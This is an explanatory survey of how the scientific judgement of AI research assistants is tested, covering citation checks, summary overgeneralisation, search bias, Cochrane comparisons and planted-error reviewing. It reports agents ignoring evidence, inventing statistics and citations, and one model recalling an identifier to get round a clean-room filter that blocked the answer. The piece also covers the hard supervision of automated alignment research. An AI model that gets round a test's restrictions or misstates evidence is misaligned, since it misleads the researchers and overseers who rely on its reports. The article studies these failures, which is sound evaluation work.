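# Evaluating the scientific judgement of AI research assistants

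## What is being measured, and against what standard

AI research assistants are software that does parts of a scientist's work. Most are built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to answer questions, write code and draft prose. Researchers use them to summarise literature, propose experiments, predict results, review papers and write up studies. A model that works through many steps with tools such as code, search and files is called an agent, and the software and instructions that let it do this are called its scaffold.

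Agents already do a good deal of ordinary research labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a similar finding by the evaluation group METR, which looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas.

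The research work that people still keep for themselves is largely scientific judgement, meaning deciding what evidence supports, which experiments are worth running, and whether a piece of research is sound. Research taste is the part of this judgement used to choose problems and experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out. Taste is hard to test because its benefits can take time to appear. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives the example of clean code and hasty code that initially pass the same tests; the clean code's advantage appears only when later changes turn out easier. Papers define these terms differently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also counts interpreting results as taste. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness narrowly as whether an experimental design can test its hypothesis, regardless of whether the idea is new, important or true.

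Clearly defining what a test measures is important for construct validity, which means that the score measures what the test claims to measure. Many AI tests fall short of this. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) from leading conferences and found very few of them rigorous. In the literature review behind Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, about half of the papers did not clearly define what they set out to measure.

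### Judgement, recall and implementation

Suppose an assistant reads a report on a small migraine drug trial in which 20 patients took the drug and 20 took a placebo. After two months, 12 patients in the drug group and 8 in the placebo group had improved. The assistant summarises the report and proposes a follow-up study.

The assistant needs judgement to decide whether the two counts justify the sentence "the drug prevents migraine", but not to copy them out. To propose a follow-up, it has to choose between, say, a larger trial and a different dose, and find a design that could produce evidence against the drug. To predict the follow-up's result, it has to consider the counts of 12 and 8 together with how often promising results from small trials fail to hold up. A reviewer of the trial has to judge which faults matter most as well as find them, since a correct remark about a mislabelled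 table is worth little if the reviewer misses that patients knew which pill they were taking. This is why the 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) graded every point in a review for its significance and evidence as well as its correctness. When writing up the results, the assistant also has to decide how strongly to word the claim.

An assistant can also reach the right conclusion without judging the evidence. If the drug is an old one that works, a model may remember that from its training and write a correct conclusion without using the trial. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured how often something like this happens. They gave agents 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without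 it. Zhang and Li then edited the data files either to remove the evidence for the right answer or to make it point to a different answer. When they credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the altered evidence, accuracy fell to 41%. In one run the agent noted that a gene was missing from the dataset, chose it anyway as the only option left, and got full marks under the benchmark's own scoring. Hiding the names of the genes raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93% on ten tasks, so prior knowledge was probably leading agents to disregard the data. The study covers only 18 questions in one area of biology, but its result is a good reason to distrust any score that counts only right answers.

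Scientific judgement also needs to be separated from implementation, meaning coding and running experiments. A grade for the finished study would mix the two, because an assistant might design an excellent follow-up trial but get the statistics code wrong, or run a pointless trial flawlessly. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this by having the tested model direct the experiments while a second, fixed model writes the code.

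### Why exam questions test little of it

For years the usual test of scientific ability in AI was a set of exam questions, each with one right answer. The best-known set is GPQA, multiple-choice questions that PhD-level experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in November 2023, against 70% for experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on new olympiad-style questions commissioned for the paper, but only 25% on sub-problems from research, each of which would take a researcher at least three to five hours. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA and between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the field, on questions drawn from live research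 projects.

Newer models have overtaken all of these, and the size of the gap was never very exact. Wang and colleagues marked the olympiad answers right or wrong but passed a research answer only if it earned seven points out of ten, so part of the difference between 77% and 25% may come from the marking. There is still reason to expect some gap, because whoever writes an exam question has already picked the problem, gathered the relevant facts and made sure that an answer exists, and much of the judgement lies in those steps. To answer an exam question about the migraine trial, a model would have to give the difference between the groups without deciding whether anyone should believe it or what to do next. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) says that a high mark establishes "scientific literacy rather than research conduct", and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) similarly says that a strong GPQA score reflects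 known science that a model has learned. Literacy still matters, because a model that knows no pharmacology will not judge a drug trial well.

### What a tester can grade against

Every test needs a ground truth, the answer it treats as correct. In an exam, this is the answer key. People testing judgement have to find a ground truth elsewhere, and it may be much less reliable than the name suggests.

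The easiest standard to apply is the source text. A tester compares each sentence of the assistant's summary of the migraine trial with the report. "Twelve of twenty patients improved on the drug" passes, and "the drug prevents migraine" fails because the report does not support it. Checking the paper settles most disputes, but a faithful summary passes even if the trial was badly run.

To find out whether the assistant would notice a badly run trial, a tester can plant an error in the trial's report. For example, they might change it so that patients know which pill they are taking, then see whether the assistant objects. The tester knows what the error is but may misjudge how much it matters. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) edited flaws into proposals for machine-learning experiments and had people with graduate training check a sample. They estimate that 86% of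 their items contain a real and consequential flaw. Testers also tend to plant one error at a time, while the weaknesses of real studies usually occur together.

Neither method can show whether the proposed follow-up is worth the money. To judge that, a tester might ask three specialists in clinical trials. Expert opinion can cover almost any question, but experts disagree and sometimes share the same mistaken view. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) offers a sensible way to handle disagreement. It uses a scientist's own solution as the reference where no ground truth exists, and proposes setting the tolerance by how far two experts differ on the same task.

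Evaluators can test an assistant's forecast by running the follow-up trial. The result shows whether the forecast was right, whatever experts thought of it. This is the most convincing standard for taste, but it is the slowest because a question's value takes time to emerge. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) observes that this value depends on what the research community later does with the question. A single result can also mislead, because a sensible trial may fail by bad luck. Evaluators can't learn how the rejected proposals would have done without running those too.

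The last standard is the record of the work, meaning the files the assistant opened, the analyses it ran and the results it threw away. If the assistant tried ten definitions of "improved" and reported only the one that favoured the drug, the write-up might look fine to a specialist, and only the log would reveal this. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied the records of agents in eight scientific domains. The agent obtained evidence but did not use it in 68% of the records, and it revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all now old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of records, on routine workflows, where the path was already clear and ignoring a result may do less harm. On problems that called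 for testing hypotheses the figure was 60%, which is still high. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so a log of its actions is stronger evidence than a log of its explanations.

### Reading the numbers

**Chance level** is the score that random guessing would get. It is 50% when an assistant has to pick the sounder of two trial designs. If the tester shows each pair twice, in both orders, and gives credit only when both answers are right, it falls to 25%. A score of 40% is therefore below chance on the first test and above chance on the second. Ebadian and colleagues report results from both kinds of test.

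**A confidence interval** shows how far off a figure could be because of chance in the sampling. In the migraine trial, 60% of one group improved and 40% of the other, a difference of 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to +50, which includes zero, so the drug may do nothing. If many teams repeated the trial and computed an interval in the same way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. With 400 patients and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about +10 to +30. Small samples also make the results of AI tests uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that their best model was 2.3 times as efficient as human experts, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, which is wide largely because they had only eight tasks. It is fairly certain that the model beat their experts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

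**Inter-rater agreement** is how often independent experts give the same verdict on the same item. Say two specialists each approve or reject ten follow-up proposals and agree on seven. If each had approved half at random, they would have agreed on about five, so seven is modest agreement. This also limits what the test can show, because an assistant that matches one specialist on seven of the ten does as well as the other specialist. Testers often respond by keeping only the clear cases. Ho and colleagues dropped papers whose reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores. This makes the labels cleaner, but the remaining questions are probably easier than those a working scientist faces.

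**A false positive** is a reported flaw that is not a flaw. A detection rate means little without the rate of false positives. For example, an assistant might check 100 trial reports, 10 of which have a serious error, and flag 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 sound reports. Of its 26 warnings, 18 would be false positives. Ho and colleagues use the term the other way round, for a flawed proposal that a model passes as sound, but their figures also show that models told to be stricter reject more good work. Under an ordinary prompt, twelve models on average passed 74% of the weak proposals and recognised 91.8% of the strong ones. When instructed to be strict, they passed only 19.9% of the weak proposals but recognised only 36.2% of the strong ones.

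**Contamination** means that the tested model has already seen the answer, in training or through a search. If the follow-up trial came out in 2024 and the model trained on text from 2025, it may be recalling the result instead of predicting it. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason, and Wang and colleagues hold back some of their questions to compare with the ones they released. Kanke gave agents papers that had appeared only weeks before. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for judging AI scientists by what they discover prospectively, and cites the protein-structure contest CASP, in which entrants predict structures that nobody has yet released.

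**Calibration** is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches its record. If a well-calibrated assistant gives many trials a 70% chance of success each, about 70% of them succeed.

A **rubric** is a written list of conditions for grading an answer. One for the migraine summary might give two points for mentioning the size of the groups and three for stating that the difference could be chance. Wang and colleagues use ten-point rubrics and have GPT-5 apply them to save the cost of human graders. GPT-5 is then an **LLM judge**, a language model that grades the output of another model or of people. LLM judges make large tests affordable, but they can miss the same things as the systems they grade. Zhang and Li found that theirs sometimes rewarded answers that ignored the changed evidence.

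### Why AI developers need to know

Forecasts of automated AI research and plans to automate alignment research (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) both assume that the systems will have good judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend in experimental taste into one such forecast, the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the choice of problems, which they did not measure, improves at the same pace. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this would be safe, even if the agents were not trying to deceive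 anyone. They argue that much of alignment research consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval would then leave mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Ebadian and colleagues built their benchmark with this kind of work in mind. The successes so far have been on easier problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

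## Checking literature summaries against their sources

A review of a whole literature can go wrong in more ways than a summary of a single report. Suppose the assistant reviews all the research on the migraine drug and writes "the drug prevents migraine", citing a 2024 trial. The trial may not exist, or it may be the small trial described earlier, which does not support such a strong claim. It may also be a large trial with a clear result, but the assistant may have left out five other trials that found no benefit. The review would then mislead the reader even though the citation is real and accurate.

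These problems are easy to confuse. A citation checker may only test whether a link opens, so a review can pass and still misstate its sources or leave most of them out.

### Whether the cited work exists

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references. In experiments by Akari Asai, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and colleagues, GPT-4o made up citations 78–90% of the time, according to a press release about their paper (Nature Asia, *Computer science*, 2026). GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Their paper presents OpenScholar, a model that looks up passages in 45 million open-access papers before it answers and then reviews its own draft. Its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

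Models that search the web also invent fewer sources, but they still invent some. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not open. Some of these pages had probably existed and since gone offline, so the team searched for them in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy of it, which was true of 3–13% of all addresses. This count would also include real pages that were never archived, so it may be too high.

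Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report with citations. Together they invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, against 4.8% for the models that ran a simpler search. Google's agent accounted for most of these inventions, with a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's rate was 3.5%, lower than that of most of the simpler systems, which suggests that longer reports don't necessarily have a higher rate of invented addresses.

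Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

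Checks of this kind can themselves go badly wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no publication. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the rest of the paper, İlter re-examined the software and reported its errors in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). Where a PDF had lost the space between an article's identifier and the next word, the software looked up the two joined together, found nothing and recorded a missing work. It also treated fragments of tables as citations, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it had labelled "phantoms" was a fabrication. A later check confirmed that 652 were real works, and 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists.

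For the new audit, İlter took the reference lists from the authors' source files, compared 9,012 scholarly references with several databases, and judged the doubtful ones by hand. Thirteen references (0.14%, 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%) were fabricated, and eleven of those were in two papers.

When fabrications are this rare, most of the references that even a good detector flags are genuine. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine references would report about 90, seven times the number of fabrications. İlter's improved software did better, but only five of the 49 references it flagged as possible fabrications were fake. It had classed the other eight of the thirteen fabrications as near matches to real works. Nine of the thirteen were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine the subject of a real paper with invented authors and a changed title or venue. Two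 of these carried the real paper's correct identifier, so they would have passed a link test.

İlter judged the references without a second coder and used an AI assistant to prepare the verdicts. Most verdicts rest on database records and general knowledge of the literature instead of a separate search. The true rate could therefore differ somewhat from 0.14%, but it is nowhere near 17%. The rate also applies only to published surveys, whose authors may have removed bad references, and not to what a model writes on request.

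### Whether the source supports the claim

A report can cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in the three top-ranked systems on a leaderboard for open-source deep research. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. Across 20 tasks, the cited pages supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

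The remaining claims were not necessarily false. The team traced each failure to the agent that had introduced it and sorted the failures into four types. In a hallucination, nothing the agent had read supported the sentence. In the other three types, the agent had read supporting material but had relied on notes with no citation, left the citation out, or cited only some of the sources needed. Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's failures and 11% of MS-Agent's. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of web pages, which is useless to a reader but doesn't make the sentence untrue. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and 95% of its failures were hallucinations. It often made up a precise statistic and cited a real page that did not contain it.

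Errors arose mainly when agents combined documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from a single page had lost important context, but 62.0% of the sentences in summaries of several pages contained a mistake. This suggests letting the orchestrator read the snippets directly. When Hirsch and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard error of each figure is about four points, so the improvement could be partly due to chance. The shares of each type of error are also approximate, because they come from an LLM judge that agreed with people on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

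So far support has been a yes-or-no matter, but a summary can also stretch what its source found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They coded a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

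- described a whole category without saying how many or which members the result covered ("parental warmth is protective");
- stated the result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied;
- recommended an action.

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, but omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

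The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts that had a generalised conclusion, and the same share for the summaries that some of the models wrote of them.

| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
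| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee calculate the rate of overgeneralisation by subtracting the 20% of abstracts that already contained a generalised conclusion. The resulting rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 range from 26% to 73%, depending on the model and the prompt.

Asking for accuracy made summaries worse in every model tested that way except Claude. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so a more specific request to keep the original's tense, sample and doses might work. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its wording less random, cut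 the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

Human writers overgeneralise too, so the team also compared three of the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new articles for other doctors. The odds of a summary containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. If 20% of the human summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which is a probability of 55%, a little under three times as high. The gap is still large, though experts who write for doctors are probably more careful than a university press office, for example.

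The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between those models' summaries and the originals. This does not prove that the models did not overgeneralise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overgeneralisation rate was 20%, almost the same as the 21% for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralised. With only 100 abstracts, the two results fell on either side of the usual threshold for significance.

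The measure is also debatable, because it compares the summary's wording with the paper's, and the team did not assess whether the broader claim was justified. "The drug reduces headaches" counts as broader than "the drug reduced headaches", and most doctors would accept either after a large, well-run trial. But a person who asks for a summary wants the paper's claims, so a model should at least indicate where its summary goes beyond them.

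The newest of these models date from early 2025, but there is some evidence that later ones also make overly broad claims. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 conclusions from systems that included models from late 2025. Overly broad claims were one of three common faults, and misstating the quality of the evidence was another. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro wrote of "high-quality evidence" that a particular diet prevents heart disease, but the expert review had rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty. A sample of 30 is too small to show whether such errors have become rarer.

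### Whether the summary weighs all the evidence

An agent can only weigh what it has read, and what it reads depends on its search. Suppose there are ten trials of the migraine drug, five in favour (+1) and five against (−1), so the average is 0. The agent's first search turns up a favourable trial, so it looks for similar ones and stops after reading three favourable trials and one unfavourable one, which average +0.5. It can cite all four correctly and still tell the reader that the evidence favours the drug.

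Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this effect by fixing the pool of documents for each question and changing only whether the supporting or opposing documents came first in the search results. They tried this on 36 tasks with Open Deep Research, a public agent. The average score of the first two documents it opened changed by 0.58 between the two orders, on a scale from −1 to +1. In 49% of the runs, those two documents pointed in a different direction from the pool as a whole. On 200 medical questions, where two smaller models each ran four rounds of search, the change was 0.24.

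The team also proposes a correction, much as pollsters give more weight to groups that rarely answer. A separate model first predicts the score of every document in the pool. Whenever the agent opens a document, the method compares the real score with the prediction and gives the difference more weight the less likely the agent was to open that document. In a pool of ten, a document with a 40% chance of being opened gets a weight of 1/(10 × 0.4), or 0.25, and one with a 5% chance gets a weight of 2. A further weight allows for searches that stop early, and the method then shrinks the correction so that a few unusual documents cannot dominate it.

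With the public agent, this method cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 on their own. On the medical questions, the full method was clearly better than the predictions but improved on a plain average of the opened documents by only 9%. It also requires the probability of opening each document, which Xiao and colleagues had because they controlled the search tool. The pool's average is a crude standard because it weights weak and strong trials equally.

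An agent may trust the wrong document. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one credible but false document to the search results, and the share of reports that adopted its conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%.

#### Comparing agents with systematic reviews

A better standard for weighing evidence is a systematic review, in which experts search for all the studies on a question, judge the quality of each and write a joint conclusion. Cochrane reviews are the best known in medicine. Jung and colleagues turned the stated aim of each Cochrane review into a question, asked agents to answer it from the open web, and compared each answer with the review. Their benchmark, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026. The main test used 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended.

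An LLM first splits each conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. Recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the agent included. Suppose an agent's conclusion about the migraine drug contains ten facts, and the review supports five, contradicts one and does not mention four. Precision is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. If the review's conclusion has eight facts and the agent's answer includes four of them, recall is 0.5. The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.45 × 0.5 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 0.47.

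An agent with web access can find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, the team built a "clean room" that blocks Cochrane's websites, pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title, and search results dated later than the review. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 with open access and 0.337 in the clean room. Every other system's score also fell, by 0.020 to 0.172. The team had to keep patching the filter. At one point DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's identifier and used it to fetch the article from another database.

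Some of the loss may not come from copying, because a filter that blocks every page with the word "Cochrane" also removes some legitimate evidence. However, in a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter rarely blocked anything harmless. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone, with no web access, and 0.300 with clean-room search, so searching for the evidence did not help it reach a better conclusion.

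These scores look very low partly because of how they treat facts missing from the review. In the clean room, the review supported 45.0% of o3-deep-research's facts, contradicted 6.3% and did not mention 48.7%. A fact that the review does not mention may be an invention, or it may be a true statement about a side effect or patient group that the review left out. Precision treats both alike, so a low score does not measure how much the agent got wrong.

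Contradictions are a better sign of error, but longer answers have more chances to contain one. In the clean room, 80.6% of GPT-5.1's conclusions contradicted the review at least once, compared with 44.8% for a small open model called DR Tulu. GPT-5.1's conclusions were also longer, with about 53 facts each compared with about 16 for DR Tulu. Per fact, DR Tulu did slightly worse, with 5.3% contradicted compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.1.

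Contradictions can be hard to judge as well. In one example from the paper, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. According to the review, surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The team counts this as an error about the direction of the effect, but the two statements may not cover the same operations. Two doctors labelled a sample of facts as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and they agreed on 69% of them. The LLM judge that did the full scoring agreed with each doctor about as often.

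The clearest evidence that agents weigh studies poorly comes from their logs. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found failures of synthesis in 18. Agents turned evidence described in their sources as "very uncertain" into claims that a treatment works, sometimes even when they had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. They also reported effect sizes that were in none of their sources. Agents failed to find or choose the right studies in six logs, so better search alone would not fix most of these reports.

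Newer models have improved somewhat. In September 2026 the team ran seven of them in the clean room on 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 0.411, and the rest scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall, 0.481, and the lowest precision, 0.264, as one would expect of a model that includes a lot in its answers. The questions differ from those in the main test, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

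No one knows what a human expert would score. The team scored the reviews' own conclusions and got 0.95, but that only shows that the scoring works. A Cochrane review can take more than two years, and nobody has paid a second group of experts to repeat a hundred of them. Two expert teams might well emphasise different facts and score far below 0.95 against each other.

#### Comparing agents with individual experts

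Asking experts to write shorter answers is easier, and Asai and colleagues did this for ScholarQABench, the benchmark they published with OpenScholar. OpenScholar beat GPT-4o on correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2, another tool for reviewing literature, by 5.5%. Nature Asia reports that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' about 50–70% of the time. At 50%, the two are level. Helpfulness is also a different standard from Jung's, because a reader can find an answer clear and useful without knowing which studies it left out. Asai and colleagues say that such systems cannot fully automate the work.

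Weighing evidence also requires judging each study, and models do some parts of this better than others. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), by researchers based mainly at the University of the Witwatersrand, tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. The models filled in a long questionnaire about each paper's methods, its results and whether it met certain criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. Three experts per paper answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge. The researchers then checked whether adding each model's answers to the experts' lowered agreement in the group. It did not for GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano, so the two models behaved like additional experts on these questions. Two Gemini 2.5 models were too lenient, often crediting a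 paper with meeting a criterion for causation when the experts did not.

Matching the experts is easier when the experts disagree. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but a high figure is easy to reach, since at least two of three people must agree on any question with two options. A standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.34. The researchers thought it exaggerated the effect of single differing answers and designed their own measures instead.

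The models were most persistently weak at judging a study's methods and noticing when a paper contradicted itself. One clinician in research training answered the more objective questions, including those about contradictions, and the team then discussed the answers until it agreed on them. Because the researchers did not have separate answers to these questions from several experts, they could not tell whether specialists would have made fewer mistakes than the models.

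## Planting errors in papers and proposals

A planted error makes a fair test only if the tester edits the text carefully. Suppose the tester starts with the report of a large, well-run trial of a migraine drug, in which neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking it. The tester changes one sentence to say that the doctors, who decided which patients had improved, did know. This is a real flaw, as a planted error must be, because a hopeful doctor may see improvement where there is none. The tester also checks that the edited report contains no accidental clue, such as a sentence in a noticeably different style, then gives the assistant the edited report and, separately, the original. The assistant detects the error if it objects that the doctors knew who was taking the drug. Its objections to the original may be false positives, but some could be correct, because published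 papers have flaws of their own.

Testers vary in how carefully they check the errors they plant. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used software to confirm that each edit changed the text, left citation identifiers unchanged and produced a readable document. These checks do not show whether an error matters, and the mildest errors include "affect" in place of "effect". For Tampered ML, Ebadian and colleagues had language models check that each edit would change the experiment someone would run, that a reader could spot the flaw without the source paper, and that odd wording did not reveal it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that a first set of errors in psychology papers was too easy for current models, and made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it.

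### Finding errors in whole papers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. All of the preprints appeared after the tested models' training data ended. The errors were of four types:

- **Numerical:** one edit changed a runtime from 4 to 6 minutes in a sentence that also gave the old runtime of 13 hours and a 200-fold speed-up.
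- **Citation:** one edit turned a cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit.
- **Mathematical:** these included flipped signs and missing terms.
- **General:** these ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the paper.

Each type of error came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The team spread the twelve errors for each paper over three copies, four to each, and kept a fourth copy clean.

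The team tested twelve systems. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost 6,000 words of instructions. Two were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available AI reviewers. The last was the team's own system, Skepthical, which checks arithmetic with Python code, equations with algebra software, and citations by downloading the cited papers. It also uses several models to read the whole paper for general problems. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then decided by majority whether each review had found each error. If the judges were unsure, one of them checked again with the full paper.

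The table shows the share of planted errors that some of the systems found, and the share of their comments on the clean copies that graders judged clearly false. The "short checklist" is a 471-word prompt, tested separately, that names the four types of error.

| System and prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False comments, astrophysics | False comments, machine learning |
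|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
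| Claude Code, full instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Given the same one-sentence request, the best and worst of the three models scored about 50 percentage points apart in both astrophysics and machine learning. The full instructions cut the gap to 24 and 30 points respectively, mostly by raising Gemini's score. A low score can therefore mean that a model did not look for errors, even if it could have recognised them.

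Running code helped when there were calculations to check. With the full instructions, Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors and 71.4% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, while the same model without tools found 79.1% and 55.0%. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations, the tools made no significant difference. When given only the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers, and it found fewer errors than the model without tools in both fields.

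Retrieval helped with citations, but only in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to download the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors there, while none of the other eleven systems found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers too, but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3%, no more than the best models found from memory. More of the errors in that field were ones a well-read person would reject at once, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, and the models' recall of its literature also seems better. The algebra software contributed less. Skepthical found 31 mathematical errors in astrophysics, but its mathematics module identified only seven of them, and the models that read the whole paper found most of the others.

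GPT-5.5 with the short checklist found almost as many errors as Skepthical in both fields, but far fewer of Skepthical's comments were false. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found only 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. Training a small model to write like a reviewer therefore does not make it good at finding errors.

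#### Scores and author names

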